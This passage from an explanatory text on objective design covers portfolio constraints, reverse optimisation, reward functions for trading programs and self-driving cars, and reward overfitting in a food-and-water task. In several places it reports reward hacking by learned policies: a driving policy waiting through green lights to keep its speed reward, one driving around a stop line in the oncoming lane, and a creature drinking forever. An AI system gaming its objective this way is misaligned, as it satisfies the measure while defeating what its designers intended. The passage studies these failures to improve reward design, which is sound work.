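Any limit that changes the optimiser's answer must give a portfolio that looks worse on the forecasts the optimiser used. In the chapter *Constraints* of their book *Asset Allocation*, Kritzman and co-authors disagree with the usual explanation that investors accept this because they don't fully trust their forecasts. They argue that most investors who knew the long-term average gains, volatilities and correlations for certain would probably still hesitate to hold a very unusual portfolio, because it could do badly for years by chance. Doing badly is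 easier to tolerate when most other investors are suffering too.

On this account, a limit on holdings is a rough substitute for the wish not to fail alone, which the objective leaves out. It would then be better to add this wish to the objective, for example as a penalty for differing from what other investors hold. The optimiser could still choose an unusual portfolio if the expected gain were large enough, whereas a fixed limit rules it out however large the gain.

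The thought experiment shows that distrust of forecasts can't be the only motive for limits. But it assumes perfect forecasts, so it can't show that limits are unhelpful when forecasts are poor, and the 74-stock test suggests that they help a great deal. In a much smaller test, *From Classical Optimization to Bayesian Integration* (Verma and Barkam, 2026) compared minimum-variance portfolios of ten US stocks with and without a 15% cap on each holding. Over the next three months, the capped portfolio gained 16.8% and the uncapped one gained 15.9%, though the capped one had a slightly larger drawdown. The returns also favor limits, but ten stocks over three months are too few to show much.

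Fund managers often have less choice, because the client sets the objective. A common instruction is to beat a benchmark, such as a stock index, while keeping the tracking error below a limit. Tracking error is the volatility of the difference between the portfolio's gain and the benchmark's. In *The Use and Misuse of Tracking Error*, the asset manager PanAgora calls this restriction ubiquitous and says that fiduciaries, the people responsible for the client's money, usually set a tight range. It argues that a constant range hurts skilled managers when a few companies dominate the index. PanAgora would benefit from looser limits, but its description of the usual practice doesn't depend on that argument.

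Such a mandate can lead to behaviour that the client didn't intend. Take the earlier example, with stocks themselves as the benchmark and a tracking error limit of 2%. The manager can hold between 90% and 110% in stocks. Since stocks have the higher expected gain, the way to beat the benchmark on average is to borrow and hold 110%. This follows the client's instruction but raises the volatility from 20% to 22%.

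Researchers revised this objective several times between 1992 and 2010 by trial and error, using algebra rather than training runs to see what it produced. *Another Look at Portfolio Optimization under Tracking-Error Constraints* (2010) gives the history. In 1992 Richard Roll worked out the portfolios that minimise tracking error, noticed that they had several undesirable properties, and proposed also limiting how strongly the portfolio moves with the benchmark. Jorion (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Tracking-Error Constraints*, objected that a manager with this mandate ignores total risk, and showed that limiting total volatility could help substantially. The 2010 paper instead fixes the manager's risk aversion and lets the tracking error vary, and reports that the resulting portfolios have several desirable properties.

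### From portfolios back to beliefs

The investor with 60% in stocks has a γ of 1.04 only if they expect stocks to beat cash by 5%. If they expect 4%, the same portfolio implies a γ of 0.83. An analyst therefore cannot infer both what an investor wants and what they believe from the portfolio alone, and has to assume one to work out the other.

Analysts often assume γ and solve for the beliefs. Portfolio Optimizer's *Mean-Variance Optimization in Practice* calls this reverse optimisation and credits it to the economist William Sharpe. If the investor can also hold cash, the expected gains above cash that would make a portfolio w optimal are

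μ = 2γΣw

Suppose an investor has 60% of their money in one stock with a volatility of 20% and 40% in another with a volatility of 30%, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. With γ = 1, the formula gives implied gains above cash of 7.2% for the first stock and 10.8% for the second. An investor who thinks 10.8% is far too optimistic has a reason to hold less of the second stock. Halving γ would halve both numbers, so the portfolio determines only their ratio.

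Goldman Sachs' Black–Litterman model builds portfolios from this calculation. It starts with the market portfolio, which holds each asset in proportion to its total market value, and finds the expected gains that would make that portfolio optimal. An investor with no views of their own gets the market portfolio. Other investors adjust the expected gains to reflect their views and optimise again. Goldman Sachs' *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (1999) shows that, without constraints, the result is the market portfolio plus a weighted sum of portfolios that represent the investor's views. The weight on a view grows as the investor becomes more optimistic about it or more confident in it.

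The method therefore starts with a portfolio that most investors would accept and chooses forecasts to match it. This sensibly addresses the failures of the basic method by keeping the answer close to a reasonable portfolio when the investor knows little. But it means that investors sometimes fit μ, which is supposed to describe the world, to a wanted outcome too. *Deconstructing Black-Litterman*, a critique from New Frontier Advisors, which sells a competing method, says the model's portfolios often contain so much borrowing or short selling that nobody could use them. It adds that the model includes an extra "tuning" parameter that makes it possible to get portfolios without short positions.

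Reverse optimisation is useful because the investor can look at the implied forecasts and reject them. The forecasts alone do not show that a portfolio is good. *Diversifying the Diversifiers and Tracking the Tracking Error* (2012) points out that any rule for dividing money between assets is optimal under some set of assumptions. An investor could divide their money by rolling dice and still find forecasts that justify the result.

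### Rewards for trading programs

A reinforcement learning program needs a reward at each step, but investors usually judge performance over a whole period. The Sharpe ratio, for example, cannot be calculated for a single day. In 1998 John Moody and colleagues proposed the differential Sharpe ratio as a substitute. It measures roughly how much the latest gain or loss raises or lowers the Sharpe ratio so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) uses it as a reward, and cites a 2001 paper by Moody and Matthew Saffell among the evidence that maximising it gives more consistent gains than maximising profit.

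*Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) gives a version that is easy to calculate. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which today's gain exceeds its recent average, and let SR be the recent daily Sharpe ratio. The reward is

z − ½ × SR × z²

With SR = 0.1, a day two standard deviations above average gets a reward of 1.8, and a day two standard deviations below gets −2.2. The program therefore loses reward by swinging between large gains and equally large losses, even if its average gain stays the same. (Above ten standard deviations, a larger gain gets a smaller reward.) The designer must also decide how many past days count as "recent". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* uses about a year of trading days.

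The 2026 paper on market impact also subtracts a penalty whenever the drawdown deepens, equal to the square of the increase multiplied by a weight the designer has to set. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) criticises the differential Sharpe ratio because it only approximates the true ratio, so a program that maximises it may learn the wrong policy. Its method optimises the exact Sharpe ratio over the whole trading period. This removes one difference between the reward and the measure, but it helps an investor only if the Sharpe ratio is what they want to maximise.

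Other designers combine several measures. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) warn that a single measure can encourage reward hacking, and propose a weighted sum of four: the yearly gain, the risk of losses, a differential return, and the Treynor ratio, which compares gains with the risk from movements in the whole market. Users set the four weights to match their own preferences, so an investor who doesn't know their γ has to choose four numbers instead of one.

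*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) uses eleven terms in the reward function of a currency-trading program. Profit has a weight of 1. The largest penalty, with a weight of 2, applies when the broker closes the program's positions because its losses are too large. The profit term already subtracts trading costs, but a separate penalty with a weight of 0.1 counts them again, which makes trading look more expensive than it is, much as a γ_trade above 1 does. Other penalties target methods instead of results, despite the textbook advice. The penalty for buying more of a currency after its price has fallen has a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.05 for buying more after it has risen, because Saidd considers the first riskier when the program trades with borrowed money.

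Saidd calls these weights a calibrated baseline, not a universal optimum, and fixed them before the main experiments. Saidd also switched the terms on in stages and found that extra penalties did not always improve the results. With all eleven terms, the program reached a Sharpe ratio of 0.765, but this was measured on its training data, so it shows little about how the program would trade in a new market. The experiment is more useful for seeing what each term does, since the software records every term's contribution at every step.

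Elaborate reward functions do not clearly lead to better trading than simple ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) reviewed 167 applications and compared those that rewarded only financial gain with those that used shaped rewards. The two groups had similar median performance, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.120). This doesn't show that shaping has no effect, because the studies used different markets, algorithms and measures. A penalty for drawdowns might also reduce them, as its designer intended, without raising the average gain.

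JPMorgan faced the same difficulty with its reinforcement learning system for placing orders, which was in its second generation by 2018. Bacoyannis and colleagues at the bank suggest that the reward could compare the price the program gets with the volume-weighted average market price over the same period. But they say only that the total reward "approximates the true business objective". Clients also care about rare, very bad outcomes, which an average can hide. The team therefore suggests ranking uncertain results by their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a client would consider just as good. A cautious client would accept a lower guaranteed amount, so the program would take fewer risks for that client.

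A program can't learn from market prices that an action is illegal, so the team has to add such prohibitions separately. For part of the system, the team avoided designing step-by-step rewards by searching directly over the program's settings and scoring each one on complete simulated orders. This saved time and improved the results. Someone still had to define that score, and the first open question the team lists is whether there is a rigorous way to account for rewards with several dimensions.

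## How do self-driving developers arrive at an objective?

Unlike investment returns, the results of a drive don't come in a single unit like money. They include delays, jolts, near misses and sometimes injuries, and a self-driving car has to weigh these against each other several times a second. Many cars do this with a motion planner, a program that compares possible paths for the next few seconds, scores each one with a cost function and follows the path with the lowest cost. Engineers have to choose the weights in that function. Other developers train a policy by reinforcement learning and have to choose the weights in a reward function instead.

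### Three ways past a pedestrian

Gu, Dolan and Lee, in *Runtime-Bounded Tunable Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual formula for the cost of a path:

C = Σ ωᵢfᵢ

Each feature f measures something about the path, such as its sharpest turn or its smallest distance to another car, and ω is the weight on that feature. Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the edge of the road ahead, and the planner compares three paths. The feature values in this example are made up, and higher values are worse.

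| | Straight on | Move over | Slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost time | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Closeness to the pedestrian | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Closeness to the lane boundary | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| **Cost with every weight at 1** | **1.0** | 1.15 | 3.5 |
| **Cost with the pedestrian weight at 2** | 2.0 | **1.4** | 3.9 |
| **Cost with the time weight also cut to 0.1** | 2.0 | 1.4 | **1.2** |

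With equal weights, the car drives straight past the pedestrian. If the engineer doubles the weight on closeness to the pedestrian, the car moves over. If the engineer also lowers the weight on lost time, the car slows down.

*Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu et al., 2018) describes a planner that ran on dozens of Baidu's self-driving cars. The planner scores a path on smoothness, closeness to obstacles and position in the lane. The smoothness cost has separate weights for the angle between the path and the lane, the path's curvature, and how quickly the curvature changes. The position cost grows with the square of the distance from the lane's centre line. The obstacle cost is zero beyond a certain distance, rises as the path comes closer, and jumps to a very large value inside a safety margin.

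That last value only has to be large enough to rule a path out, so the engineers did not have to judge exactly how bad a collision is. They also treated traffic rules as fixed limits instead of penalties, so saving time can never justify breaking one. The weights determine the choice among the remaining paths.

### Tuning by simulation and test drive

*An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Xia and colleagues, 2018), a second Baidu paper, describes how engineers traditionally chose such weights. Engineers tuned them in a loop of simulations and road tests, starting with simple scenes and moving on to harder ones. When the weights failed in a new scene, the engineers adjusted them again or added parameters. Testing took most of the time, because engineers needed thousands of driving scenarios to evaluate a single set of weights.

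Choosing weights gets harder as the number of cost terms grows. Gu and colleagues mention an earlier planner with thirteen terms, and argue that with so many it is hard to predict the effect of changing one weight or to justify any particular set of weights. They propose ranking the features by priority instead. Their planner compares paths first by distance to stationary objects, then by distance to moving ones, then by how sharply the car would turn, brake or accelerate, and last by how closely the path follows a reference route.

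A strict ranking would behave absurdly, since a path one centimetre further from a parked car would beat a much smoother one. The planner therefore sorts each feature's values into wide bands, called buckets, and treats paths in the same bucket as equally good on that feature. A wider bucket makes the feature matter less. The engineer sets the order of the features and the width of every bucket instead of setting weights, and someone still has to judge which settings produce better driving. When Gu and colleagues tried three settings in a simulated street, one passed close to parked cars and braked late for a pedestrian, while another kept well clear and braked early.

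Experts still often tune planner weights by hand, according to *Parameter Tuning Under Uncertain Road Perception in Driver Assistance Systems* (Greiser, Rathgeber and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by BMW engineers. The right weights depend on the vehicle and the situation, so hand tuning becomes too much work as driver assistance covers more situations.

Their own method deals with a problem like the late steering in the earlier lane example. A lane-keeping system uses a camera to estimate the centre of the lane, and the estimate is often wrong in poor light or where the markings have worn away. An engineer who tunes by feel may choose weights that compensate for the camera's errors. Greiser and colleagues avoid this by using two cost functions. The first describes the driving they want, measured from the true centre of the lane. The planner minimises the second, which uses the camera's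 estimate. A search program tries different weights in the second function, simulates the resulting drive on recorded data, and keeps the weights whose drive scores lowest on the first.

To find the true centre of the lane, the team had a driver keep to the middle while the car recorded its position. On 132 seconds of driving that the search had not used, the planner did better with the tuned weights than with the first function's weights. The test is short, but the design is good because it separates what the engineers want from how they get the planner to do it. The team still picked the first function's five weights by hand, and describes the choice as arbitrary within reasonable bounds.

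### Taking the weights from human drivers

Baidu's answer to the slow tuning loop was to infer the scoring formula from human driving, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues applied it to the part of the planner that decides how fast to go along a chosen path:

1. Record expert drivers and the traffic around them, and discard the moments with no obstacles or changes of speed. Baidu started with over 1,000 hours of driving and kept 718 million recorded moments.
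2. For these moments, generate random alternatives to what the driver did next. There were 2.8 billion of them, or about four per moment.
3. Describe the driver's choice and each alternative with the same 21 measurements, including speed, acceleration and the distance to the nearest obstacle.
4. Use a small neural network to turn the measurements into a score at each point in time, and add up the scores, with a learned weight for each point.
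5. Compare the driver's total with the totals of the alternatives from the same moment. If the driver's total is worse, count the whole gap as an error. If it is better, subtract a twentieth of the gap from the error.
6. Adjust the network and the time weights to reduce the error, going through the data about twice.
7. Test the result in more than 3,400 simulated cases of about two minutes each, and then on the road.

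Step 5 compares only driving from the same moment because highway driving differs so much from driving through a crowded street. If the program pooled them, it could treat the difference between the roads as a difference between good and bad driving. Fan and colleagues tested this method against a network that learned to tell human driving from random driving without regard to the situation. In simulation, neither version had a collision, but the one with same-moment comparisons kept jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) along the road within the set limit 98% of the time, compared with 71% for the other.

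Baidu's cars then drove more than 25,000 miles with the tuned function between April and July 2018, and the paper describes their performance as good. It does not compare the function with hand-tuned weights, so it is unclear how much the tuning helped. People still chose the 21 measurements and the limits used in testing, and the method assumes that a human driver's choice is usually among the best available.

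Uber applied for a patent on a similar idea in 2017. *Automatic tuning of autonomous vehicle cost functions based on human driving data* (Kazemi, Panikulam and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that takes a recording of a human drive and has the planner make its own plan for the same situation. The program calculates the cost of both plans with the planner's cost function. If the human's plan has the higher cost, the program adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. It can also adjust other settings, such as the distance at which the car starts to avoid a lane boundary.

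In the pedestrian example with every weight at 1, the planner goes straight on at a cost of 1.0. Suppose the human driver moved over, which costs 1.15. Raising the pedestrian weight to 1.2 makes both paths cost 1.2, but lowering the lane-boundary weight to 0.75 also makes them equal, at 1.0. Developers can't tell from a single drive whether the driver cared more about the pedestrian or less about the lane boundary, so the method needs drives in many situations.

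Setting every weight to zero would also close the gap, because every plan would then have a cost of zero. The patent therefore includes an optional margin, which requires the two plans' costs to differ more when the plans are less alike.

The patent suggests fitting separate weights for different cities (such as Pittsburgh and Phoenix), driving styles (sporty or cautious) and vehicle types. It states that the method can eliminate manual tuning and give better results, but a patent is not evidence that Uber's cars used the method or that it worked.

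### What the published reward functions would accept

Knox and colleagues also examined the reward functions in 19 driving papers published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen of the papers clearly used reward shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. One of the thirteen penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Another penalised having the turn signal on.

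The main test compared two cars, one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays parked. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the car that crashes the higher return.

The reward function in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) subtracts 10 for a collision. A car travelling at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 every 0.1 seconds, so it makes up for the penalty in about 0.2 seconds of driving.

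For the two functions that preferred parking, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. They compared the results with the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which they estimated by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. Even the stricter of the two functions scored driving above parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

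The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, but even a tenfold error would not change the result. A fairer objection is that these were research projects in simulators, one of the nine was a racing game, and none of the researchers proposed deploying the policy. Still, anyone reusing one of these functions in a real car would need to know how little it penalizes a crash.

### How large should the crash penalty be?

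Suppose, for example, that a reward function gives a car 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 50 for completing half of it, and 0 for staying parked. If the penalty for a crash is 10 points, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40, which is more than it would score by staying parked.

With a penalty of 60, crashing halfway gives −10 and parking is better. But a car that usually arrives may still do better than a parked one. To find the break-even point, let p be the share of trips on which the car arrives, and set the average return from driving equal to the return from parking:

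G(park) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here 0 = 100p − 10(1 − p), so p = 1/11. The car completes one trip for every ten that end in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance as follows:

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The 0.5 accounts for the half trip before each crash, which gives (0.1 + 0.5) × 10 = 6 km. So under this reward function, driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes less than once every 6 km.

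The car earns 10 points per kilometre, so the formula here reduces to the penalty divided by 10. A penalty of 1,000 gives one crash per 100 km. To require less than one crash per million km, the designer needs a penalty of about 10 million, which few people would guess when the whole trip is worth 100 points.

The penalty sets how much progress the car should give up when that is the only way to avoid a crash. A car that can avoid a crash without giving up progress will do so under any of these penalties, so the break-even point does not predict how often a trained car will crash.

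Knox and colleagues suggest measuring everything in money, which lets developers choose the penalty without watching any training runs. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Government agencies use this figure to price small changes in the risk of death. If driving is worth $2 per kilometre to everyone involved, the break-even point is one death per 5.8 million km. A regulator may well demand a lower death rate, since this is only the point at which driving becomes better than not driving.

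As mentioned earlier, a beginner may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is large. Here, a beginner that crashes every 100 metres earns only one point between crashes, so it does better by parking if the penalty is above 1.

Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raise the penalty in stages. In this example, the penalty could start at 0.5, rise towards 10 as the car approaches one crash per kilometre, and eventually reach 10 million. This is reasonable, but they left it to later research to show that it works in practice. Motion planners avoid the problem altogether because they calculate the penalty for a collision before moving, rather than learning about it by crashing.

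### The case for a simple reward

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues that using long weighted sums of terms as rewards causes many of the problems in driving research. It examines Roach, a well-known program for the driving simulator CARLA. Roach's reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. The speed term rewards matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light, so Roach earns the full speed reward there by standing still. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and in some training runs Roach learned to wait through the green light for the next red one. In most of those runs it later stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

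CaRL's reward has one main term, the percentage of the route completed at each step:

r = RC × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car is driving properly and lower if it isn't. For example, the speeding factor falls from 1 to 0 as the car goes from the speed limit to 8 km/h above it. A car that completes 0.1% of the route at 4 km/h over the limit therefore earns 0.05 instead of 0.1. If it also exceeds two of the six comfort limits, it earns about 0.042. Serious errors, such as collisions, end the drive. T is an extra penalty of 1 for a collision or running a red light, and zero for other errors.

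A car can collect only 100 points on a route, so it gains nothing by waiting or driving in circles. The simple reward also made better use of computing power. When Jaeger and colleagues made the training batches four times as large, the average driving score fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 with the simple one. The simple reward's lower score at the original batch size helps explain why earlier researchers added so many hints. With 300 million steps of experience and some other changes, CaRL reached 64. A planner with hand-written rules still scored highest, at 73, though it had advance information about the test scenarios.

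CaRL's reward fails Knox and colleagues' test because a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points, while a parked car gets 0. The 1-point crash penalty cancels only 10 to 20 metres of progress on the CARLA test routes, which are one to two kilometres long. Jaeger and colleagues chose a small penalty so that a beginner would not lose reward by starting to drive. Their policy still hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach did, probably because a crash also ends the drive, so a car that could have finished the route loses the remaining 50 points.

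The reward is also more complex than its main term suggests, because its designers had to set six conditions that end a drive, five factors and a list of comfort limits. One factor lowers the reward as the car moves away from the centre of its lane. Knox and colleagues count this kind of term as shaping. Without it, the program learned to drive but ignored lanes, and its driving looked unnatural. The team set wide comfort limits in CARLA because it had no human reference values for the simulated cars, and it warns that the resulting driving might not be comfortable in a real car.

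Jaeger and colleagues returned to a weighted sum for a second simulator, nuPlan. NuPlan's own score weights route completion, time to collision, speed limits and comfort at 5, 5, 4 and 2. Copying these weights into the reward and doubling the training raised CaRL's score from 91.3 to 93.9, beating the best rule-based planner. This reward worked because nuPlan already had a definition of good driving, but they don't recommend it in general because it led to worse driving in CARLA.

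### One policy for many sets of weights

Apple researchers trained a driving policy on many sets of reward weights instead of choosing one. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy, called Gigaflow, which learned by self-play, meaning that it controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in simulated traffic. The reward combined the usual terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying in the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each road user got its own random weights for these terms, and the policy received those weights as input along with what it could see of the road.

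The policy therefore learned how to drive for any set of weights in the range. Some of the simulated drivers were cautious, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic. Each driver could see its own weights but not anyone else's, so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours. After training, an engineer can change the driving style by changing the input weights, without retraining the policy.

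Gigaflow drove 1.6 billion km in training and outperformed the best specialised programs on three driving benchmarks. These benchmarks use different criteria for good driving. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. NuPlan has no penalty for running red lights, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, so a car can gain points by running one. In a separate simulation, Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km between incidents.

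Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to use it in a real car. They list every term in their reward. A step lasts a tenth of a second, and v is the speed in metres per second.

| What the car does | Reward | Range of the weight C |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a waypoint on its route | 0.25 | fixed |
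| Hits another vehicle | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Hits the edge of the road | −C × (1 + 0.1v) | 0 to 1 |
| Crosses the line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Brakes, accelerates or turns hard | −C per step | 0 to 0.01 |
| Stays near the centre of the lane | depends on distance | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Points along the lane | depends on angle | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
| Moves along the road at 2.5 m/s or more | up to 0.00025 per step | fixed |

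Waypoints are about five seconds apart. At 10 metres per second and with the highest collision weight, hitting a vehicle loses 2 points, which equals the reward for reaching eight waypoints. Ignoring the small terms, the break-even point is about one crash every 400 metres. Apple's results with a similar kind of reward show that a policy can crash far less often than this, at least in traffic where driving safely seldom means giving up much progress.

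The Tartu policies had driving scores of about 30 on a CARLA benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93. To find out why, Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. They estimate that 84% occurred because CARLA defines a violation more broadly than their reward did. Their reward penalised a car for touching the stop line while the light was red, but CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line and not yet fully entered the intersection when the light turns red. In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane, because the line covered only the car's own lane.

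The policies also ignored many stop signs. The team had left out a penalty for failing to stop because the Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are much more common there. In 62% of the 117 violations the team watched, the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. So the reward produced most of the yielding that the team wanted in Tartu, but CARLA's scoring requires cars to stop at the sign.

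For these tests, Sisask and colleagues set nearly all the weights to the highest values used in training. Someone has to choose the weights even when the policy can handle many sets of them. Designers must also decide how widely the weights should vary in training, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) argues that this decision becomes the new design work. The paper also compared a simple reward, covering only goals, collisions and leaving the road, with one that added terms such as comfort and lane position. Policies trained with either reward had trouble adapting from self-play traffic to traffic that followed a standard model of driver behaviour, and those trained with the longer reward had more trouble.

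The newest self-play research still uses hand-written reward terms. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) follows Apple in using a sum of terms with random weights. The reward penalises running red lights, driving against the lane direction, speeding and reversing. It rewards speed along the lane and reaching the goal, and subtracts a little at each step so that the car doesn't stall.

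### Where human data and ratings come in

Cars that learn only from copies of themselves may settle on conventions that no human driver shares. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call these conventions "effective but alien". Earlier researchers tried to prevent them with more elaborate rewards and more varied simulations. Cornelisse and colleagues consider these methods brittle and labour-intensive, and instead add a small amount of recorded human driving to the training.

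*SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to produce part of the reward. The policy gets a higher reward when it drives as the model predicts a person would, so the designers don't have to write a formula for human-like behaviour. This term supplements self-play, and designers still have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the rest of the reward.

But human driving is not always what people want. Jaeger and colleagues scored recordings of human drivers on nuPlan and found that almost all the programs they tested kept to the speed limit better than the humans did. They note that people often speed a little on purpose to arrive sooner. A designer who copies human drivers will copy this too, unless another term in the objective discourages it.

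People can also judge the driving instead of demonstrating it. Official safety statistics measure driving quality only partly. California, for example, has required companies to report how often self-driving mode is switched off in their test cars, including when a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who takes over early makes this number look worse while preventing collisions. The number also doesn't reflect how difficult the roads were.

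Waymo's benchmark *WOD-E2E* (2025) uses human ratings to evaluate driving in rare situations. Its 4,021 recorded stretches of driving, about 12 hours in total, show events that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. Several responses to such an event may be acceptable, so comparing a program's path with the recorded driver's can be misleading. Waymo instead built a measure called the Rater Feedback Score from human raters' preferences.

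The ratings replace a hand-written formula as the task's metric for good driving in these scenes. But the test is open-loop, meaning the program proposes a path through a recorded scene without driving it. Other road users can't react to the path, and the program never has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes.

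## Does a reward function that looks right in testing stay right elsewhere?

Designers judge a fitted objective by the behaviour they see in testing, and every test uses particular conditions, such as one learning algorithm, one set of roads or one stretch of market history. Overfitting means adjusting an objective so closely to those conditions that it works worse under others. Booth and colleagues define a reward function as overfitted to the test conditions if some alternative does worse in the test but better over the whole range of conditions that matter. Both comparisons use the task metric, because two reward functions can put their returns on different scales.

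In driving, the policies that Sisask and colleagues trained for Tartu scored badly in CARLA, and the weighted sum that suited nuPlan also led to worse driving in CARLA. But each simulator has its own definition of good driving, so these results don't show how much of the poor performance came from the fitting. The clearest experiments use a much simpler world in which the task metric stays the same.

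### 5,196 reward functions for one creature

Booth and colleagues used Hungry Thirsty, a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task. As before, the creature cannot eat while thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. In this version it has 200 steps and can move, eat or drink on each one. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step.

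A reward function for this task assigns a number to each of four states, in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither. The task metric would be [0, 0, 1, 1]. The team let each number take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped the functions that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 functions.

They trained ten policies on each function with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the rewards it expects. They ranked the functions by how long the creature stayed fed over all of training, then changed one setting of the algorithm, such as the discount factor or the learning rate, and ranked them again. The learning rate controls how far each new experience shifts the algorithm's estimates.

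They compared two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Setting | Values compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |

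Even at 0.12, a function that beats another under one setting has only about a 56% chance of beating it under the other. Averages over ten training runs are noisy, which explains some of this disagreement but not all of it. Over 1,000 further runs, the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] kept the creature fed on about 24% of steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and on about 3% with 0.99.

The team also compared four learning algorithms, using 107 reward functions that people had written. The values of τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The most extreme case was [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], which scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Training lasted a million steps, so the creature was fed on 23% of them with DDQN and on about one in 9,300 with A2C.

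The gap between these two scores is exaggerated because the team chose this function for having the largest one. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a ninefold difference, but the gap is only about half as wide.

Overfitting a reward function to one algorithm matters when a team upgrades the algorithm but keeps the old reward function. It also matters in research, where a new algorithm may seem better than an old one only because somebody tuned the reward function to suit the new one. It may not harm a designer who never changes the algorithm.

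### How experts came to reward endless drinking

In the think-aloud study described earlier, Booth and colleagues had 30 participants each choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. The reward function had to work wherever the food and water were. The team checked each submitted function by calculating its best policy and testing whether that policy kept the creature fed as long as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1] did. This check doesn't depend on the participant's algorithm, so any failure was due to the reward function.

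Of the 30 functions, 25 (83%) passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) passed with them as far apart as possible.

Participant P25 submitted the reward function [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under this function is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. Being fed and not thirsty gets the highest reward, and being hungry and thirsty gets the lowest. Participant P23 submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which works when the food is close but fails when it is far away.

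To see why with a rough calculation, suppose the creature leaves the water, reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps (the average time before it gets thirsty), then walks back and drinks. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest.

| | P25, food 9 steps away | P23, food 9 steps away | P23, food 3 steps away |
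|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Eat for ten steps | 8.65 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Walk back thirsty | −9 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Drink | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Return from the trip** | **2.65** | **14.05** | **11.35** |
| **Return from drinking for as long** | **8.7** | **14.5** | **8.5** |

P25's function gives a reward of 0.3 for every step at the water, and 29 such steps are worth far more than a meal followed by a long walk while thirsty. A better learning algorithm would only make the creature drink more reliably. With P23's function, a three-step trip to food is worthwhile but a nine-step trip is not, so a designer who tested only the easy layout would see nothing wrong. In reality, the creature often gets thirsty on the way to distant food, which makes the long trip even less attractive.

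The team traced these mistakes to how participants thought about reward. Of the 30 participants, 83% graded the four states from best to worst, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Understanding this did not always prevent mistakes. P23 warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could keep the creature at the water, but then submitted a function with that reward.

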